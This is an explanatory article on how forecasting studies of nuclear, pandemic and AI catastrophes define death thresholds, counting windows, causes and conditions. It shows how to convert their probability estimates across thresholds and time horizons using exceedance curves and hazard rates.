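# How Forecasting Studies Define Catastrophe, and How to Convert Their Estimates to Other Thresholds and Time Horizons

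## What does a forecast of catastrophe have to specify?

A catastrophe forecast is a probability that some very large harm, usually defined by a number of deaths, will happen by a given date. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI) have few or no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so researchers ask specialists in the hazard, generalists with good forecasting records, and sometimes the public to estimate the probability. Some studies set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 deaths, and others at a million deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity, or extinction. The dates run from a few years ahead to the end of the century. Two estimates can therefore look contradictory only because they use different thresholds or dates.

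Even within a single survey, estimates can differ widely depending on the event being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys about once a month. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050. The median expert's estimate for an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

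One person could give all three of the panel's estimates without contradiction, because they don't all cover the same event or make the same assumptions. A harm event requires only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while a catastrophe requires the deaths, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive, which is over 800 million at today's population. The 62% also assumes nothing about the pace of AI progress, whereas the 1% and the 5% each assume a particular pace.

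### Where the figures come from

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from people. The judgements are given as numbers because people interpret words too differently. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations, reports that when senior scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they thought it could cover varied between them by a factor of about 10,000. Morgan also warns that people who know a subject well cannot always predict it, and is most doubtful when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Most of the catastrophes in these studies depend on such behaviour.

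Forecasting studies often recruit domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the hazard rather than a forecasting record, and superforecasters, who are generalists with very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses "superforecaster" only for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site. The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022, had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up part of it with the institute. Superforecasters earned their records on geopolitical questions that were resolved fairly soon, so those records are weaker evidence that their forecasts of events by 2100 are accurate.

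Studies usually publish the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. If the median is 62%, half the experts answered 62% or more and half answered 62% or less. The median answer may come from a different respondent on each question, so "the median expert" does not refer to one particular person.

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. Murphy and colleagues point out that without them, forecasters with opposed views can each claim afterwards to have been more accurate. Even carefully drafted questions can be misunderstood. Murphy and colleagues had to drop one about AI use in school lessons because so many panellists had misread it.

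None of this makes the forecasts accurate. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, admits that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He argues for collecting them anyway because people who argue about policy already rely on such probabilities, mostly without stating them.

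### The parts of a question

A complete question specifies six things: the measure of harm, the threshold, the counting window, the time horizon, the cause and the conditions assumed. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, covers four of these in its one sentence. The cause is an AI malfunction, and the time horizon is the start of 2032. The measures of harm are deaths and economic damage in 2021 dollars, and reaching either threshold, 100 deaths or $1 billion, is enough. The sentence gives no counting window, so a forecaster who has only that sentence must guess how long after the malfunction a death still counts. It also assumes no conditions, which is a good choice but requires the forecaster to average over every way the years to 2032 might go.

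The measure of harm is the kind of damage that counts: deaths, money, or something harder to quantify. Many questions allow more than one. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives as examples of catastrophic harm more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's harm-event question also uses $100 billion, but its threshold for deaths is 50, which is 20,000 times lower. Meeting either threshold is enough, so a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody would count towards LEAP's 62%. A forecaster who gives 62% to "50 deaths or $100 billion" can therefore give at most 62% to 50 deaths alone, and perhaps a good deal less.

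The threshold is the smallest harm that counts as the catastrophe. It can be an absolute number or a share of the population. If the world's population keeps rising, a threshold of a tenth of humanity will mean more deaths in 2050 than it does now.

The counting window is the period over which deaths are added up to see whether they meet the threshold. Suppose a disease kills 200 million people a year for ten years. It kills a billion people in any five of those years, well over a tenth of today's population, so it is a catastrophe on LEAP's definition, which uses a five-year window. It would not be one with a one-year window, because it kills only about a fortieth of the population in a year.

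People easily confuse the window with the time horizon, which is the date by which the event must happen. LEAP's experts estimated the probability of the same catastrophe, with the same five-year window, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

A forecast has to specify which causes count, which can range from any cause to one kind of malfunction. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of an AI-related one. A single forecaster's probability for a narrower cause can never be higher than their probability for a wider one that includes it.

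Conditions are what the forecaster must take as given. In Morgan's teaching example, a colleague estimates the drive time to the airport assuming normal traffic, with no ice storm or presidential motorcade. LEAP's conditions are whole scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI. A probability of catastrophe that assumes the rapid scenario applies only if that scenario occurs. Calculating the panel's overall probability requires averaging the conditional probabilities across all the scenarios, weighted by the chance of each.

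### The exceedance curve

Hold the measure, the window, the cause and the conditions fixed, and two quantities are left to vary: the threshold x and the time horizon T. The exceedance probability is the chance that harm reaches or passes the threshold by that date:

P(harm at least x by date T)

A published forecast of a death toll is normally one such probability, for one x and one T. The exceedance curve plots the exceedance probability on the vertical axis against x on the horizontal axis, with T held fixed. The curve is close to 100% at the left, where a few deaths are enough, and falls towards the right as the required toll grows. It ends at the whole human population, where the exceedance probability is the probability of extinction. Because both quantities span many powers of ten, engineers usually draw both axes on logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies the value by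 ten.

The idea comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. They held that "a single number is not a big enough concept to communicate risk" and that doing so takes a whole curve (quoted in *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity*, 2021). The later paper adds that whole curves are difficult to compare, so insurers and others reduce them to a few numbers. When the curve is for fatalities, engineers call it an FN curve, where N is the number of deaths (TU Delft, *Risk Curve*).

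Elicitation can produce such a curve one point at a time. Morgan's colleague gives a probability of 0.65 that the drive will take more than 40 minutes and 0.98 that it will take less than 60. These answers give two points on an exceedance curve for driving time, 65% at 40 minutes and 2% at 60. The colleague's probability of a drive over 50 minutes must then lie between 2% and 65%, because every drive over 60 minutes is also over 50, and every drive over 50 is also over 40.

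Any coherent set of answers obeys two rules. The first is the constraint that the exceedance probability cannot rise as x rises. Every disaster that kills at least 100 million people also kills at least a million, so the higher toll cannot be more probable. Someone who gives a 10% probability to at least a million deaths and 4% to at least 100 million implies a 6% probability that the toll falls between the two. Swapping the answers would imply a probability of minus 6%, which is impossible.

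The other rule is that the exceedance probability cannot fall as T moves later, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. On the graph, the curve for 2100 lies on or above the curve for 2050 at every threshold. LEAP's medians for slow AI progress follow this rule, rising from 0.08% by 2030 to 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.

Morgan writes that such judgements are subjective but not arbitrary, and must conform to the laws of probability. If every member of a panel follows both rules, the medians will too, as long as the same people answered every question. If different people answered different questions, the median may rise with the death toll only because the respondents differed. The rules also apply only when the rest of the question stays the same. For example, a forecaster could give a 5% chance of catastrophe given rapid progress and a 4% chance of some smaller disaster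 given slow progress without breaking either rule.

### Hazard rates and event rates

Probabilities are awkward to do arithmetic with, because they stop at 1. Rates have no upper limit, and most conversions go through them. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it stays constant for t years. Cut those years into a great many short steps, and in each step the chance of escaping the event is 1 minus something tiny. Multiply all these chances together and the chance of escaping for the whole period comes to e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The probability p that the event does happen is the remainder:

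p = 1 − e^(−ht)

The product ht is the event rate for the whole period, r. Solving for it gives

r = −ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If events of this kind can recur and arrive independently of one another, r is also the average number of them to expect in the period. Dividing r by the number of years gives back the hazard rate.

*Estimating Transition Probabilities from Published Evidence* (Gidwani and Russell, 2020), a tutorial for people who build medical models, gives an example in which 40 of 100 people with congestive heart failure die within four years. The four-year probability of death is therefore 0.40. The event rate over the four years is −ln(0.60), or 0.511, and dividing it by four gives a hazard rate of 0.128 per year. That corresponds to a probability of 12.0% in any one year, slightly below the rate because a patient who dies early in the year is no longer at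 risk for the rest of it. An annual probability of 12.0% leaves 60 of the 100 patients alive after four years, which matches the data, while dividing 40% by four gives 10% a year, which would leave about 66 alive.

The calculation assumes that the deaths were spread evenly over the four years. If the hazard changes from year to year, r is still the correct total, but dividing r by the number of years gives only an average. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, distinguishes risks that make sense as yearly figures, such as an extinction-level asteroid, from risks attached to a one-time event, such as the arrival of one particular asteroid. With a one-time event, nearly all of the hazard may fall in a single year, in which case the average doesn't describe any of the years well.

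Each threshold has its own event rate. *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013) uses the same formula for accidents, with a separate rate for accidents above each death toll. In its fitted model, the toll expected to be exceeded once in 100 years is 170 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 to 1,100. The toll with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a given year is 320, with an upper confidence limit of 4,200. Both are points on an exceedance curve, and the uncertainty is already very wide at these tolls, which are far smaller than those in catastrophe forecasts.

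Some exceedance figures are per event rather than per year. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) starts from the probability that a power cut costs more than a given sum. Multiplying that probability by the number of power cuts per year gives the annual frequency of power cuts above that sum. A per-event figure has no time horizon of its own, so applying it to a period requires the number of events in that period.

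Hazard rates can be multiplied because the chances of escaping the event in successive periods multiply. The chance of getting through one period at double the hazard is the same as the chance of getting through two such periods in a row at the original hazard. If the chance of escape was 40%, doubling the hazard makes it 40% of 40%, or 16%, so the probability of the event rises from 60% to 84%. Doubling the 60% directly would give an impossible probability of 120%.

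| Probability | Event rate | Probability × 2 | Probability after doubling the event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 1.99% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 20% | 19% |
| 40% | 0.511 | 80% | 64% |
| 60% | 0.916 | 120% | 84% |
| 90% | 2.303 | 180% | 99% |

At 1% the two methods give nearly the same answer, so people who work only with rare events can multiply probabilities without noticing the error. At higher probabilities, multiplying can give impossible results. Gidwani and Russell mention an analysis of smoking cessation in which the analysts multiplied smokers' chances of survival, which were already high, by ratios from another study to estimate the chances for people who had quit. For some ages and groups, the estimated chance of survival was above 1.

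## Which death tolls and other thresholds have forecasting studies used?

Thresholds in the main forecasting studies range from 50 deaths to the death of everyone alive, with no standard set in between. Most researchers have picked a round number of deaths or a round percentage of the world's population. Some have added sums of money or counted survivors instead of deaths.

### From 50 deaths to 100,000

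LEAP's harm-event question has the lowest threshold. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would cause "the deaths of at least 50 people or $100 billion in damages" by the end of 2050. The experts' median was 62%, while superforecasters gave 70% and members of the public 35%.

The institute's summary of the results doesn't explain the choice of 50, but a low number is useful because an event of that size could happen soon enough to show whose forecasts were better. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031.

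The XPT also had some low thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's biological risk forecasts with the institute, lists questions about biological attacks that kill 1,000 or 100,000 people, with separate versions for states and for other groups. Attacks by states that kill 1,000 people have at least one precedent from the last century, Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War, but attacks of that size by other groups have none.

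Another XPT question was about pathogens that escape from laboratories and kill at least 1,000 people. Because an outbreak's origin may never be known, the institute planned to have experts estimate the chance that it started in a laboratory, and to count that chance as a fraction of an event. An outbreak with a 30% chance of a laboratory origin would add 0.3 to the total.

A later study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), used a threshold of 100,000 deaths. To study whether large language models (LLMs) make biological attacks more likely, the researchers asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models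 and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, so the higher figure is probably the relevant one. Both figures cover a single year, so they look small beside forecasts that run to 2050 or 2100.

### A million deaths

In October 2024, seven forecasters from the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the probability that each of 16 kinds of catastrophe, from war to alien invasion, would cause "more than 1M direct deaths in any one year" over the next ten years. They described these catastrophes as potential precursors of existential risk. They put war at 23%, natural pandemics at 22% and AI at 10%, although individual answers on AI ranged from 1% to 40%.

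The forecasters put the war in Ukraine at about 200,000 deaths in two years and the Rwandan genocide of 1994 at about 800,000 in 100 days, so neither would have met this threshold. The one-year window makes the threshold harder to reach when deaths are spread over many years. The forecasters also mention an estimate of 3 million excess deaths in Russia in the ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed, which is three times the threshold but averages only 300,000 a year.

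The 16 probabilities also cannot be added together, because one event may belong to several categories. If a country used an AI-designed biological weapon in a third world war, Samotsvety would count it under AI, biological weapons, war and world war.

For pandemics, the group also tried replacing the number of deaths with a share of the population. A million deaths is 0.0118% of the population expected in 2029. Pandemic deaths passed that share in 12 of the last 100 years, in four separate runs of years. In the 1920s, when the population was about 2 billion, the same share was about 240,000 deaths. Historical frequencies for a fixed number of deaths therefore count disasters that had to be much worse, relative to the population, than a disaster would have to be now to kill as many people.

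*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, also used a million deaths, but as one level on a scale. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts judged how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do in the five years to late 2030.

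The scale has five levels of severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The middle level, "substantial" harm, means 1 to 99 casualties, or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm goes up to a million deaths, or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm to a whole civilisation. On this scale, LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths would count as substantial harm, while its $100 billion threshold is at the edge of catastrophic.

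Severe financial losses stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls under no level. Perhaps catastrophic losses started at $10 billion in an earlier version of the scale.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points of probability across the five levels. Someone who put 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points on levels 1 to 5 would give a 20% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.5. The panel's actual estimates for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, were close to this: a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.49. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

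These percentages are means, whereas most of the other studies report medians. A few very high answers can pull the mean well above the median. For example, if nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. This may explain part of the difference between this study's results and the others'.

A threshold that either deaths or economic damage can meet implies an exchange rate between the two, and the rates differ widely. LEAP's harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion) implies $2 billion per death, the Metaculus question on AI malfunctions (100 deaths or $1 billion) implies $10 million, and the Delphi study's catastrophic level (1 million deaths or $100 billion) implies $100,000. A disaster that does $10 million of damage per death would become a LEAP harm event at 50 deaths, with $500 million of damage, and a catastrophe in the Delphi study at 10,000 deaths, with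 $100 billion of damage. So an expert in that study could expect a "catastrophe" and still think a million deaths very unlikely.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, perhaps money because it is easy to quantify, and that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 21.5% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the panel's probability of more than a million deaths.

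### Nuclear war and ten million deaths

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked for the probability that by 2045 "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would kill more than 10 million people within five years. Several smaller attacks could therefore together count as a catastrophe. Between March and May 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters answered the main survey. Experts needed five years of experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

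Williams and colleagues chose such a high threshold partly because nuclear weapons differ from other weapons in their ability to kill on a massive scale within minutes. They also thought that preventing any use of nuclear weapons gets more attention than preventing the worst outcomes, and that the best policies for one may not be the best for the other.

That is a good reason for a high threshold, but the threshold fits badly with the title. The researchers say they wanted to know how likely the world is to get through a century without nuclear weapons being used again. If a nuclear weapon destroyed a city of a million people in 2030, nuclear peace would be over, but the event would fall far short of their definition of a catastrophe. So the 5% is not an estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon will be used.

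Williams and colleagues list some earlier surveys that were closer to that question. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 11 nuclear experts for the probability of any use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, not counting a warning shot, and their median was 29%. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median was 20%. Neither threshold included a number of deaths.

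In 2015, the Project for the Study of the 21st Century set its threshold at the other extreme, asking 50 national security experts about a nuclear conflict that would kill more people than the Second World War, or about 80 million. That is 1% of today's population but was more than 3% in 1940. Williams and colleagues give the median forecast as 5% over 25 years in their text but 6.8% by 2030 in their table, so anyone converting it should check the original poll.

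### Percentages of humanity

The XPT covered many hazards, and the institute used a percentage for its main definition of catastrophe. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and records that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which seems to swap the two numbers. Participants made forecasts alone and then joined teams, where they argued about the answers and wrote up the best case for each side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither group had changed the other's views much.

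The XPT defined a catastrophe as an event that, within five years, kills "at least 10% of humans alive" at the start of that period. Four years later, LEAP used almost the same definition, with "more than" in place of "at least". Readers can therefore compare the two studies' estimates without converting the threshold, although the panels and the rest of the wording may still differ.

LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether an AI disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people). Some expected smaller disasters to come first and make one that large less likely by pushing governments into protective measures. Someone with that view could give a high probability to a disaster that kills 50 people and a very low probability to one that kills 800 million.

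The institute kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because it worried that participants discussing how a disease might kill a tenth of humanity could write down dangerous ideas. It asked these questions in surveys at the beginning and end instead, and did not request reasons. Only seven experts on biological risk completed the final survey, so their medians depend on very few people.

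The main tournament used a threshold for pathogens of more than 1% of the population dying within five years. Participants could look for precedents for such epidemics, whereas human extinction has no comparable historical rate. Most teams put the historical rate of these epidemics at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, although estimates ran from 0.1% to 0.5% depending on the period and on which epidemics they included. Several teams noted that if the usual rate continued, the chance of such an epidemic by 2100 would be about 20% to 24%.

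Metaculus's series on catastrophes by 2100 uses thresholds of a 10% and a 95% fall in the world's population. Even a 95% fall would leave 400 million people, more than now live in the United States.

### A billion deaths, extinction and collapse

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. They used three thresholds for harm before 2100: at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. A billion people were about 15% of humanity at the time and are 12.5% now. Asking the same group about several thresholds was useful because it gives several points on one exceedance curve.

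The survey was informal, however. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's own advice to take the results "with a grain of salt", since many biases could have affected them. One is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. Beard and colleagues add that people who fill in a survey at a conference may influence each other's answers.

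Experts may also think a high threshold is impossible to reach. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work from 2018 in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts doubted that this could happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need to have. Afterwards, only one expert still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be enough to stop it. If Manheim had only sent a questionnaire, the experts might all have given a probability of zero.

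Some published figures have no clear threshold. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. Some claims were about extinction, and others were about the collapse of civilisation or a global catastrophe. For the rest, the original researchers had not considered how severe the event would be. Those figures can't be converted to another threshold, because they don't correspond to any point on the horizontal axis of an exceedance curve. Beard and colleagues also found that 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

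The XPT defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so an event could count as extinction even if a few people survived. Fewer than 5,000 people is a tiny share of humanity, but the difference from literal extinction could matter to a forecaster who thinks that some isolated group would probably survive.

Williams collected estimates of biological risk, many of which use definitions close to extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate is 2.05% for human extinction by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord's is 3.3% for an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2120. Metaculus's is 0.17% for a population fall of more than 95% by 2100. The XPT's biorisk experts gave 1.01% to a population below 5,000 by the same date, six times the Metaculus figure even though the outcome is more severe. The different thresholds cannot explain this, because a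 more severe outcome should be less likely, so the two groups must have disagreed about the risk itself.

The most elaborate definition comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, with eleven participants who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical, and published it in 2024. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse without recovery. A collapse qualified if world output fell below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population fell below 1 million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last for at least a million years without a break.

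World output of $1 trillion a year would be about 1% of the current level, or $125 per person at today's population. The million-year condition is harder to meet. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so a forecaster would have to believe that survivors would fail to recover for more than three times that long. Anyone who expects survivors to rebuild eventually will give this catastrophe almost the same probability as extinction. The definition does not specify a number of deaths, because a population can also shrink through a lack of births.

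By the end of the project, the median was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. The medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for a broader set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, over the next thousand years. Because this question used both a longer period and a broader definition, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the closer agreement.

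### The thresholds on one scale

These conversions assume a world population of 8 billion. Where money or other harm could also meet the threshold, only the deaths appear.

| Study and event | Threshold | Head count | Share of 8 billion | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, AI harm event | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion | 50 | 1 in 160 million | End of 2050 |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | At least 100 deaths, or $1 billion | 100 | 1 in 80 million | Before 2032 |
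| XPT, nuclear weapon use | More than 1,000 deaths | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 2024 and 2030 |
| Williams and colleagues, AI and biorisk | More than 100,000 deaths | 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | During 2028 |
| Samotsvety, 16 categories | More than 1 million direct deaths in one year | 1 million | 0.0125% | Ten years from 2024 |
| Saeri and colleagues, AI risks | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion or intangible harm | 1 million | 0.0125% | Late 2030 |
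| Oxford survey, lowest threshold | At least 1 million deaths | 1 million | 0.0125% | 2100 |
| Williams and colleagues, nuclear weapons | More than 10 million deaths in five years | 10 million | 0.125% | 2045 |
| XPT, pathogens | More than 1% dead in five years | 80 million | 1% | 2100 |
| XPT, catastrophe | At least 10% dead in five years | 800 million | 10% | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| LEAP, catastrophe | More than 10% dead in five years | 800 million | 10% | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
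| Metaculus series, lower threshold | Population falls by 10% | 800 million | 10% | 2100 |
| Oxford survey, middle threshold | At least 1 billion deaths | 1 billion | 12.5% | 2100 |
| Metaculus series, upper threshold | Population falls by 95% | 7.6 billion | 95% | 2100 |
| Adversarial collaboration, population collapse | Fewer than 1 million people for a million years | Fall of 7.999 billion | 99.99% | Begins before 2100 |
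| XPT, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | All but 5,000 | 99.9999% | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Oxford survey, highest threshold | Human extinction | 8 billion | 100% | 2100 |

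## What else in the wording decides whether an event counts?

Small differences in wording can decide whether an event counts, even when two questions share the same threshold. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the panel estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models.

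### Which deaths, and over how long?

The table below tests four past disasters against three thresholds: Samotsvety's one million deaths in one year, the XPT's death of 1% of humanity within five years, and the death of 10% within five years, which both the XPT and LEAP use to define a catastrophe. The XPT used the 1% threshold only for pathogens, but it can be applied to a war too. The older death tolls and populations are rough estimates.

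| Disaster | Deaths | World population at the start | 1 million in one year | 1% in five years | 10% in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, from 1347 | 25 million in Europe, perhaps 80 million overall | 400 million | Pass | Pass | Unclear |
| 1918 influenza | 17 to 50 million | 1.8 billion | Pass | Pass, except on the lowest estimates | Fail |
| Second World War | 80 million | 2.3 billion | Pass | Pass | Fail |
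| COVID-19 | 7 million reported, at least 15 million excess | 7.8 billion | Pass | Fail | Fail |

All four events killed at least a million people in a single year, but none clearly killed a tenth of humanity within five years. The Second World War would have had to kill about 230 million people to reach that threshold, nearly three times its actual toll.

Whether the 1918 influenza meets the 1% threshold, which was then 18 million deaths, depends on the estimate used. Most estimates of its toll are well above that, and some reach 100 million, but the lowest are around 17 million. Whether it counts affects forecasts, because forecasters use past pandemics to estimate the chance of another. If the Black Death and the 1918 influenza were the only pandemics to qualify between 1347 and 2022, the historical rate is 0.3% a year, about the figure most XPT teams used. Without the 1918 influenza,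 the rate is half that.

The Black Death is the only one of the four that might have met the 10% threshold. It may have killed a third of Europe's population, according to doc.surf's *Global catastrophic risk*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. That would be about 25 million people, or 6% of humanity, with most of the deaths occurring within five years. Whether the total reached 10% depends on deaths in Asia and the Middle East, where the records are much worse. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* puts the tolls of the Black Death and the Mongol conquests at about 20% of humanity each, but over decades. A 20% toll spread evenly over 20 years is 5% in any five-year period. The Astral Codex Ten article concludes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe under the XPT's definition.

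The XPT's forecasters ran into the same problem with nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most put the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of the threshold. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team said that such choices can change the final probability by a factor of ten or more.

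Whether COVID-19 meets a death threshold can depend on which deaths count. Countries have reported about 7 million. Many deaths went unreported, so researchers also estimate excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal times. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates about 15 million for 2020 and 2021 alone. Likelier's *The top 10 causes of death* quotes a WHO fact sheet that attributes 8.8 million deaths directly to the disease in 2021.

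Switching from reported to excess deaths doesn't change any result in the table. Even 30 million deaths would be less than half of the 78 million needed to reach 1% of the world's population. The switch does matter for the threshold of 10 million deaths within five years used in the 2024 survey on nuclear catastrophe. A pandemic like COVID-19 would reach that threshold only if excess deaths were counted.

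Whether indirect deaths count could matter even more for nuclear war. Many XPT forecasters thought that killing a tenth of humanity would take either a large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Samotsvety's definition covers only "direct" deaths. A strict reading would exclude the famine, which might kill more people than the explosions.

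LEAP's wording presumably refers only to deaths from the catastrophe itself, which would have to exceed 800 million, and most forecasters probably read it that way. Read literally, though, the institute's summary counts everyone who dies during the five years, whatever the cause. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so nearly 4% of the people alive today will die within five years anyway. If those deaths counted, a disaster that killed another 500 million people would meet the threshold.

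### What counts as the cause?

If a terrorist group used AI to help design a virus that killed a billion people, the event would clearly count under the XPT's question on genetically engineered pathogens. Many XPT forecasters would probably have counted it under AI as well, since Hadshar reports that they mentioned both bioweapons and nuclear weapons when discussing how AI might cause a catastrophe.

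Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the same overlap in their Delphi study. They put harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under "dangerous capabilities" if misuse, an accident and an AI system's own aims could each lead to it. They write that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both.

A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?*, has a stricter rule. Harm counts if people start a campaign that an AI then largely runs, but not if they use AI merely as a tool, as they might use Photoshop. If the case falls somewhere in between, its creator will cancel the question. The terrorists' virus could count, not count, or lead to cancellation, depending on how much of the work the AI did.

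As with Samotsvety's 16 categories, overlap means that risks by cause need not add up to the total. For any two causes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 5% chance of one from an engineered pathogen, and both figures include a 3% chance of a catastrophe from a pathogen designed with AI. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 12%. Adding the two figures gives 15% because it counts the 3% twice.

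Adding up the probabilities of many overlapping categories gives a meaningless total. The Delphi panel gave 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years, and those alone add up to at least 180%. Based on the published percentages, the panel's probability of a catastrophe from at least one of these risks could be anywhere from the largest single figure, if the same few scenarios account for all of them, to close to 100%.

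The XPT's figures have the opposite problem, because the separate causes add up to less than the total. The superforecasters' median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for other natural causes. These add up to 7.98%, but the median answer to a separate question about the total was 9.05%. For extinction, the causes add up to 0.47%, and the total was 1%. Double counting would make the sum too large, so it cannot explain these gaps. Perhaps the superforecasters were allowing for dangers that had no question of their own, such as a war without nuclear weapons. Medians for separate causes also don't have to add up to the median for the total, even if each person's answers do.

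Exclusions also affect whether an event counts. The 0.05% comes from a question on catastrophes without a human cause. A footnote quoted in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that the question's rules explicitly excluded natural pandemics, even though they seem to fit that description. The superforecasters gave natural pathogens 1%, twenty times as much as all the other natural causes together.

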